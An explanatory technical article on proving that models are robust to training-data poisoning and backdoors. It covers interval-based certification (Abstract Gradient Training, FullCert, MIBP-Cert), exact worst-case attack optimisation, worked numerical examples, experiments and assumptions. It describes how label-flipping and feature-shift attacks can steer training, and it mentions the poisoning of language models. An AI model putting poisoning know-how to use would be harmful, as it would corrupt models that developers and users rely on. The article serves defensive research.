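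After training, the program calculates the range of each class's score for a test input over all parameters within the final limits. If the lowest score of one class is above the highest score of every other class, poisoning within the budget cannot change the prediction. For backdoors, the program calculates these ranges over every permitted trigger as well. Voting methods also limit the effect of the poison in a backdoor attack, so the paper's claim that they cannot handle backdoors is too strong, but Abstract Gradient Training can also prove that no permitted trigger would fool a clean model.

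### An example with one weight

Suppose a model predicts w·x, starts at w = 0, and trains on four examples that all have x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is ½(w·x − y)² and the learning rate is 0.5. The attacker may set one label to any value from −1 to 1.

Each example's gradient is w − y. At w = 0, this is −1 for the three clean examples and between −1 and 1 for the fourth. The average therefore lies between −1 and −0.5, and the first step moves w to a value between 0.25 and 0.5. These limits are exact, since a label of −1 gives 0.25 and a label of 1 gives 0.5.

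The second step has to start from the whole range. With w between 0.25 and 0.5, an unaltered example has a gradient between −0.75 and −0.5, while the altered one can reach 1.5. The highest average gradient is

(1/4) · [ 4 × (−0.5) + (1.5 + 0.5) ] = 0

and the lowest is −0.75. The lower limit stays at 0.25 and the upper limit rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. The attacker cannot reach either value, because a label of −1 now gives 0.375 and a label of 1 gives 0.75.

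| After step | Calculated limits for w | Values the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.875 | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.0625 to 1.25 | 0.4375 to 0.875 |
| 4 | −0.3125 to 1.719 | 0.469 to 0.938 |

The gap appears because w occurs twice in the update. If m is the average of the four labels, the new value is

w − 0.5 · (w − m)

Both occurrences of w are the same number, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated. It finds the new lower limit by taking w = 0.25 in the first place and w = 0.5 in the second. The expression simplifies to 0.5w + 0.5m, so each training step halves any earlier difference in w. The true range has width 0.25 after one step and never exceeds 0.5. The calculated width, W, becomes 1.5W + 0.25 at each step, so after 20 steps it exceeds 1,600.

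If the sign of w·x decides between two classes, the method can certify the prediction for x = 1 after three steps but not after the fourth, even though no permitted label would ever make w negative.

The bounds are also loose for networks with many parameters because the program picks the n most harmful examples separately for each parameter. Altering one example might raise one weight the most, while altering another might raise a second weight the most. An attacker who can alter only one example has to choose between them, but the calculation allows both. It also allows the attacker to alter an example differently each time it appears in a batch, whereas a poisoned example in a stored dataset stays the same throughout training.

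### Arbitrary examples require clipping

The calculation needs a limit on the size of each gradient. In the one-weight example, a label of −1,000 would produce a gradient of 1,000 and move w to about −125 in one step, and a more extreme label would move it further. If the attacker can insert examples with any content, w has no finite limits.

Gradient clipping solves this problem. If clipping keeps every example's gradient between −κ and κ for each parameter, and the attacker may replace n examples in the batch, then

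highest average gradient = (1/b) · [ the sum of the b − n largest uᵢ + nκ ]

With κ = 1, the first step in the example gives the limits 0.25 and 0.5 again, but now they hold whatever the attacker puts in place of one training example.

Sosnin and colleagues say their framework leaves the model and the learning algorithm unmodified, which is true when the attacker can make only limited changes to existing examples. If the attacker can supply arbitrary examples, the developer must have clipped the gradients during training. A bank that trained its fraud detector without clipping could not later obtain a certificate against such an attacker.

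### Retinal scans, digits and electricity use

The experiment most relevant to medicine used OCTMNIST, a collection of about 97,000 small retinal scans. The network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and classified each scan as normal or abnormal. The researchers first trained it without the rarest class of scans, which showed drusen (deposits under the retina). They then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, 3,000 of which showed drusen and might have been poisoned.

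If the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before fine-tuning when about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch might be mislabelled. Below that number, a hospital could fine-tune on the drusen scans knowing that the network would be more accurate on these test images than before. The paper gives the share of drusen scans in each batch as 50% in its main text but 30% in its appendix. If the appendix is right, 600 wrong labels would be a third of the drusen scans, not a fifth.

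This result depends heavily on the first stage of training. The certificate assumes that the first network was clean, and fine-tuning changed only its final layers, which left most of the network fixed. Changes to the images were also harder to certify against than wrong labels. Allowing each pixel to shift by up to 0.02 in about 500 scans per batch brought the guaranteed accuracy below that of the original network. The guarantee against backdoors was weak even without poisoning. Allowing a change of 0.009 to each pixel of the test image reduced certified accuracy to less than 50%.

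On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compared their method, Abstract Gradient Training, with randomised smoothing of labels and with Deep Partition Aggregation, which took a vote of 3,000 models. Because the attacker could only flip labels, the researchers first reduced every image to 32 numbers using a statistical method that ignores labels. Abstract Gradient Training certified more than smoothing when the attacker could flip only a few labels, but it did not do better than Deep Partition Aggregation at any number of flips. Its advantage is that the developer has to train, store and run only one model.

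The MNIST run was also extremely short, with only three parameter updates, because each batch contained all 60,000 images and the program went through the data three times. Large batches help because n altered examples have less effect on the average of 60,000 gradients than on the average of 100, and a short run helps because each update widens the limits.

In a test on household electricity use, the researchers varied these conditions one at a time. Larger batches gave tighter bounds on the prediction error, while wider or deeper networks gave looser ones. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also made the bounds loosen faster. The researchers also attacked the network by changing the training data to push two selected parameters in different directions. The attacked training runs stayed close to the clean one, well inside the calculated limits. Much of the gap between the attacked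 runs and those limits is probably due to loose bounds, although a better attack might get closer to the limits.

Sosnin and colleagues say that the extra computation usually makes a training step take less than twice as long as normal. In their experiments, steps took about 1.3 to 2.1 times as long on three of the tasks, but almost ten times as long on the retinal scans.

### Small shifts in every example

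Lorenz and colleagues developed a similar method, FullCert, for an attacker who cannot change labels but may shift every feature of every training example by up to ε, and every feature of the test input as well. FullCert also uses intervals, so its certificates cover poisoning and test-time attacks together.

The shifts it can cover are very small. The researchers trained a network to tell ones from sevens in MNIST, with ε = 0.0001 for both the training images and the test image. Starting from random parameters, they reached a certified accuracy of about 60%, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest change possible in an image file with 256 brightness levels, so an attacker who had to save the poisoned images in such a file could not make a change that small.

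Lorenz and colleagues also analysed why the limits can grow out of control. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. Since every training step subtracts a gradient from a parameter, the parameter's interval can never shrink. A second problem arises when the interval reaches the values at which training would normally settle. In the one-weight example, training raises w when it is below its best value and lowers it when it is above. Interval arithmetic applies the increase to the upper limit and the decrease to the lower one, so the limits move apart when they should converge.

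They conclude that fewer training steps give a more precise result. They also found that certified accuracy was higher when a network began close to its final state, which they achieved by first training it on 100 examples that the attacker could not touch.

### Solving each training step exactly

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, avoided much of this looseness by replacing interval arithmetic within each training step. Suppose a small network calculates

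max(0, a − b) − (a + b)

where a and b each lie between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic finds that the first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 4, so the result lies between −4 and 2. But a − b can never exceed a + b when b is not negative, so the result is never above 0. Interval arithmetic misses this because it forgets that both parts contain the same a and b.

MIBP-Cert writes each training step, including the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the parameter update, as a set of equations and inequalities. An optimisation program then finds the smallest and largest values each parameter can take, so a network with 100 parameters needs 200 optimisation problems per step. Between steps, MIBP-Cert keeps only these limits, because describing the entire training run exactly would take too much computing power.

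In the one-weight example, this would give exactly the values the attacker can reach at each step. In larger networks it still loses some precision between steps, because separate limits on two weights allow combinations of values that no dataset would produce.

The table gives the average certified accuracy, in percent, of the three methods on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half circles. The attacker could shift every training point. The FullCert results come from the FullCert paper, so the training conditions were not identical.

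| Largest shift per feature | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| 0.001 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 81.4 |

The extra precision made a difference only at the largest shift. The MIBP-Cert paper also claims that its results varied much less between training runs than FullCert's, but its table seems to mix units. The table gives standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 3.6 to 11.2 for FullCert. With 200 test points, accuracy can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so 0.05 probably means five percentage points. In that case, MIBP-Cert varied about as much as FullCert at the two smaller shifts and about half as much at the largest.

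On a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient, MIBP-Cert certified correct predictions for 94% of test cases when each measurement could shift by 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At a shift of 0.01, the figures fell to 51% and 38%.

MIBP-Cert can also describe changes that a simple distance limit cannot. The researchers used a survey of 714 people over 50 to predict how often they visited a doctor. Some people had not answered the questions about mental health, so the certificate allowed each of those missing answers to take any valid value. Going by the percentages in the paper, no choice of those answers could change 70 of the 71 test predictions. That number was 68 when every missing answer in the survey could take any valid value, and 65 when people might have overstated their mental health by one level.

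The result could be useful to someone who has to work with incomplete records, even though no attacker is involved. However, the model was right for only 40 of the 71 people when the researchers treated all the answers as accurate, so many of the certified predictions were wrong.

The precision takes a lot of computing time. For a network with about 100 parameters, each pass through the Two-Moons data took 19 seconds at the smallest shift, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. The time also depends on the budget. During the first two training steps, the optimisation program explored four branches of possibilities with batches of 10 and a shift of 0.01, and 174,552 with batches of 100 and a shift of 0.1.

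### One framework for poisoning, deletion and privacy

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, November 2025) combines interval methods and optimisation methods in one framework. It offers several ways to calculate the limits, so a developer can get tighter limits by using more computing time. It can also describe the possible parameters with more complicated shapes than a separate interval for each one, which capture some of the relationships between parameters.

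The framework also applies to two problems that don't involve poisoning. The first is deleting a customer's record from a model's training data. Limits that allow for the removal of any one example can show that retraining without the record would leave a given prediction unchanged. The second is private prediction, which adds noise to a model's answers instead of to its training. The usual method adds enough noise to hide the largest effect that one record could have in any dataset. A proof that no record has such a large effect on this particular model can justify adding less noise.

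### Finding the exact worst case

All these methods can fail to certify a prediction that is in fact robust. The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026 avoids this by describing the attack, the complete training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. For each training example, a variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 otherwise, and the budget requires

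Σ sᵢ ≤ n

Further equations describe every parameter update, so the only freedom left is the attacker's choice of data. The program then maximises the harm J.

The program tries permitted datasets, each of which is a real attack. It also divides the possible attacks into groups and proves an upper limit on the harm that any attack in each group can cause. It can then discard groups that cannot contain a more harmful attack than the worst one found so far. When the highest limit among the remaining groups equals the harm from that attack, the program has found the exact worst case. If it runs out of time first, the highest limit is still a valid certificate.

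The researchers sped up the search for strong attacks by swapping a few poisoned and clean labels at a time and retraining many versions of the model in parallel. They tightened the upper limit by calculating narrower ranges for the model's scores on the test data before the main search. In a test on 80 measurements of iris flowers, where the attacker could replace eight examples, the narrower ranges improved the certificate but did little to help find better attacks.

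All the experiments used models with a single linear layer and datasets of 80 to 320 training examples. In the label-flipping experiment mentioned in the first section, the program found the exact worst case within an hour for at most five flips. The number of possible choices grows quickly with the number of flips. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100, which the researchers' retraining program could check one by one, but about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

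Exact solutions can also show how an optimal attack works. In one experiment, the attacker could change 50 of the 320 labels in a diabetes dataset and aimed to maximise the loss throughout training. The best attack made the loss swing up and down, so training never settled. An interval calculation could have bounded this damage but would not have produced the attack.

The same equations would be correct for networks with more than one layer, but they would be much harder to solve. Every unit that can be on or off adds a yes-or-no variable for each example at each step, and the unknown weights in one layer multiply the unknown outputs of the previous layer.

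### What the proofs take for granted

Each certificate holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) note that one could drop the assumption about order by taking the worst gradients in the whole dataset instead of those in the current batch. That would make the limits considerably wider.

A fixed order also means that each poisoned example must replace a clean one, because adding a record could change the order. A program that shuffles its data may arrange 1,001 records quite differently from 1,000, even with the same seed, which would change almost every batch. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids this problem by using a hash function.

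The proofs also treat the learning rate, the number of steps and the design of the network as fixed. Developers often choose these based on the results of earlier training runs. If those runs used poisoned data, the attacker may have influenced the choice, and a certificate for the final run does not cover that influence.

In Abstract Gradient Training, the attacker's budget applies to each batch, not the whole dataset. The electricity experiment had about 200 batches of 10,000 records, and one setting allowed the attacker to alter 100 records in each batch. The certificate for that setting covers up to about 20,000 altered records if no batch contains more than 100 of them, but it does not cover 101 in a single batch. If the attacker altered only 100 records in total, the certificate would be valid wherever they fell, but far too cautious because it allows for about 200 times as many.

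Finally, the budget measures changes from a reference dataset, which the papers treat as clean. Data that an attacker may already have altered can also serve as the reference if it differs from the clean version by no more than the budget. But the method provides no evidence that at most n examples per batch are poisoned, so that claim needs separate justification. If the data already contains far more poison than that, the certificate may guarantee the attacker's chosen answer. Experiments that begin with a pretrained network also need that network to be clean, and those that measure certified accuracy need correctly labelled test cases.

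FullCert also assumes that its calculations are exact, although computers round numbers as they calculate. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be negligible, but in principle rounding errors could make a calculated limit slightly too narrow.

### Why the bounds become vacuous

In a deep network, each layer can make the intervals much wider. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. If each input is off by about 1 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by about 1. Interval arithmetic has to cover the case where all the errors add up, so it allows for an error of 10. An attacker might cause such an error in one unit, but could hardly do so in every unit of the layer at once. If five layers each multiply the width by 10, the final interval is 100,000 times as wide as the first. Training makes this worse, because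 the weights are also intervals and the calculation has to go back through the layers in reverse.

With many classes, the program has to show that the top class beats each of the others, and the standard loss function becomes harder to bound. This function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are ten classes and each score lies between −1 and 1. A class can have a probability of at most about 45%, which it reaches when its own score is 1 and all the others are −1. Interval arithmetic gives every class this upper limit at the same time, so the ten limits add up to about 450%. The bounds on the gradients then include combinations of probabilities that can't occur. Sosnin and colleagues report that their guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes than for those with two classes or a numerical answer.

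Long training repeats the process, and smaller steps do not help if the developer takes proportionately more of them. In the one-weight example, 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5 produce an interval about 1,660 wide, and 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 produce one about 8,600 wide. The range the attacker can reach is no wider than 0.5 in either case.

Label attacks on classifiers are especially hard to bound because a flipped label is a large change. On a half-moon dataset, allowing five flipped labels per batch made the bounds about as wide as allowing small shifts to 200 points.

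Because of these problems, the certified models are far smaller and simpler than those in use. The largest network in the MIBP-Cert timing tests had 152 parameters, while the smallest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 600 million. A language model also chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so every prediction is a classification problem with many classes, and its training involves far more than the three updates in the MNIST experiment. Interval methods are fast enough to run on somewhat larger networks, but they certify nothing if the resulting limits permit every possible answer.

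Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their approach with voting. In the earlier example, 180 of 250 models classified a scan as benign, and the answer was safe against 54 changes. Suppose each change flips one label in one model's data. If proofs about the separate training runs showed that 150 of the 180 "benign" models would keep their answer after any single flip, the attacker would need at least two flips to change each of those 150, and the vote would be safe against 79 flips. But each model trains on only a small part of the data, so a single flipped label affects its gradients more, and its limits are harder to keep narrow.
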